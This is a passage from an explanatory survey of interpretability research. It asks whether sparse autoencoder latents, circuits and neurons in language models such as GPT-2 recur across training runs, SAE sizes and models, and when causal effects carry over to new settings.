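Latents without a match had worse labels on average, but some had very good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had an entirely different label. So an accurate label does not guarantee that another training run would produce the same latent. Judging by its subtitle, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SAEs that do well on functional measures.

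The percentage of shared latents depends on the SAE and how it is trained. It rose with longer training and fell as Paulo and Belrose added more latents. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and previous studies of smaller SAEs for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the latents that don't recur. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, under a looser definition of a match than Paulo and Belrose's. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

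Removing a random sample of the unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. The unstable latents were also more often about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels but in only 11.3% of the labels for stable latents. The removal result is hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's finding that most of the latents with the largest effects in GPT-2 had no match in a second SAE. Delisle and Tan attributed their finding to a few unusually large activations, so the two studies may differ in how they handled such activations.

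The unstable latents didn't recur individually, but the subspace they spanned was largely the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs often produce different directions within a shared region, as in the rotation example. If the plural latent failed to recur, the researcher might still be able to make a claim about a subspace. She could check whether patching the corresponding subspace in a second SAE has the same effect on the verb.

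### SAEs of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger SAEs come closer to a definitive list of features, one that is unique and complete and whose features can't be broken down into simpler ones. They compared SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents by moving latents from one SAE to another.

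Some latents in larger SAEs captured information that smaller SAEs missed. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's average reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Other latents in larger SAEs mostly repeated information the smaller ones already contained, and adding them to a smaller SAE made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the smaller SAE's versions.

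Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents to see whether those latents break down further. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Many of these parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs. A larger SAE may therefore have one latent for Einstein where a smaller one uses several more general latents.

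But this doesn't show that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining those parts. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and a direction can be close to a sum of other directions even if later layers use it as a single unit. Leask and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that no single SAE size is right for every purpose.

### Many circuits in one small network

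Circuits have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs for this task through different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then accepts either.

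Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, there were on average 536 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons that agreed with their activations, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

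These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits can count as different when they differ by only one connection. The task also has only four combinations of true and false inputs, which leaves few ways to rule out an explanation. Language models face a much greater variety of inputs, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several operations at once, at least for up to four operations. But the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. In a larger network that recognised handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

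Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. They accept that larger models might not have this problem, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

### When several decompositions can be correct

One reply is that an explanation can be correct without being unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but give identical predictions. Physicists choose whichever suits the problem. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes of SAE for each task.

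Joshi and colleagues point out that how much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. A probe that reads both rotated latents can still recover whether the subject is plural by computing $(z'_1 - z'_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Changing the number without turning the sentence into a question takes more care, because adding 1 to the first rotated latent changes the activation by (0.71, 0.71), which affects both properties. Editing a single fact requires even more precise knowledge of what each direction does.

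This reply works as long as the decompositions give the same predictions about everything the researcher cares about. Two circuits may give the same results on every test sentence but different results on sentences that matter later. A researcher looking for a model's deception mechanism can't treat them as equally good if only one remains active in a new situation. Pluralism also doesn't justify claiming to have found *the* circuit, so someone who accepts several explanations should describe each as one account that fits the tests so far.

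### Neurons and features that recur in other models

Finding the same features in many networks would be some evidence that those features are more than a product of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs across five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other models over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they did the same with random rotations of the other models' neurons.

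In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) beat the baseline by more than 0.5 on average, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. The neurons above this threshold usually had clear interpretations. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. The low percentage doesn't mean that the models represent mostly different things, because a neuron in one model might correspond to a combination of neurons in another.

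*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a separate study of five GPT-2 models, found that ablating such neurons significantly increased the models' loss, so the neurons do matter to the predictions. But two neurons can respond to the same text and both be important without having the same effect on the output. To show that their effects match, researchers would have to compare which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely.

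Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by another group that identified corresponding SAE latents across language models with different architectures. However, two SAEs can look more alike because they share starting weights, regardless of the language model. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection. They think this probably helped other researchers match latents between layers.

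Steering results also show some agreement between models. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and they suggest that the models may have similar concepts. But a badly constructed dataset would also steer poorly in both models, so part of the correlation may come from the questions in the datasets.

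### Similar geometry, similar role and similar content

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if their architectures differ or one works with text and another with images. Their evidence came from comparing which inputs each model represents as similar.

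In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores simply because they are wider or deeper. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling how inputs were paired between the two models. Suppose similarity rises from 0.30 for small models to 0.50 for large ones, but the score after shuffling also rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The excess over chance is then 0.20 for both, so the apparent convergence disappears.

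After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs. Nearest neighbours still matched substantially across models, but the distances between them did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and local measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between their results doesn't by itself show that models are similar locally but not globally.

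Two models could represent inputs with identical geometry and still use a feature differently. Suppose both place "The keys near the cabinet" close to "The dogs near the window" and far from "The key near the cabinet". One might use the direction that separates plural from singular subjects to choose between "are" and "is", while the other uses it only to choose between "their" and "its" later in the sentence. To compare the feature's causal role in the two models, a researcher has to make corresponding changes in both and check whether the same outputs change.

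Even if a direction plays the same causal role in two models, it may not represent the same thing in both. It could track whether the subject is singular or plural in one model, and whether the first noun is singular or plural in the other. To tell, the researcher would have to test both models on a sentence like "Near the cabinets, the key", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular.

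### What has to stay the same for an effect to carry over

Nobody can test every prompt and every model, so researchers must rely on assumptions about which differences matter. Transportability is the study of when a causal effect found in one setting also holds in another. Joshi and colleagues take the idea from Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl.

The simplest case is a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose that setting the plural latent to zero lowers the logit difference by 2.4 in plain sentences and by 1.0 in sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. If 90% of the test sentences are plain, the average effect is 2.26. In legal text, perhaps only 20% are. The researcher can estimate the new average with

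$$E^{*} = \sum_s E(s)\,P^{*}(s)$$

where $E(s)$ is the average effect in sentences of type $s$ and $P^{*}(s)$ is the share of that type in the new text. Here the estimate is 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.28.

This estimate assumes that the effect within each type is the same in legal text as in the test sentences. It would be wrong if legal vocabulary or long sentences also changed the effect. The formula also needs a value of $E(s)$ for every type in the new text. If the researcher never tested sentences with adverbs, she can't determine the latent's effect in them by reweighting her other results.

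When only the prompts change, the model's weights stay the same, so a feature's effect on any particular prompt is fixed and researchers can always measure it by rerunning the network. Fine-tuning may change the effect on the same prompt. In a different model, researchers first have to find a corresponding feature and then assume, or preferably check, that later layers use it in the same way. Similar activations support the claim that two features correspond, but not that later layers use them in the same way.

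Joshi and colleagues argue that unexamined assumptions of this kind explain why edits to a model's factual knowledge can fail on a paraphrase. They leave open whether researchers can predict, before making an edit, which prompts it will work on. The steering results suggest this will be difficult, because the relevant difference may be something nobody would think to record. If someone tested a vector only on questions where the trait answer was "B", the average effect could be accurate for those questions but have the wrong sign when the answers were swapped.
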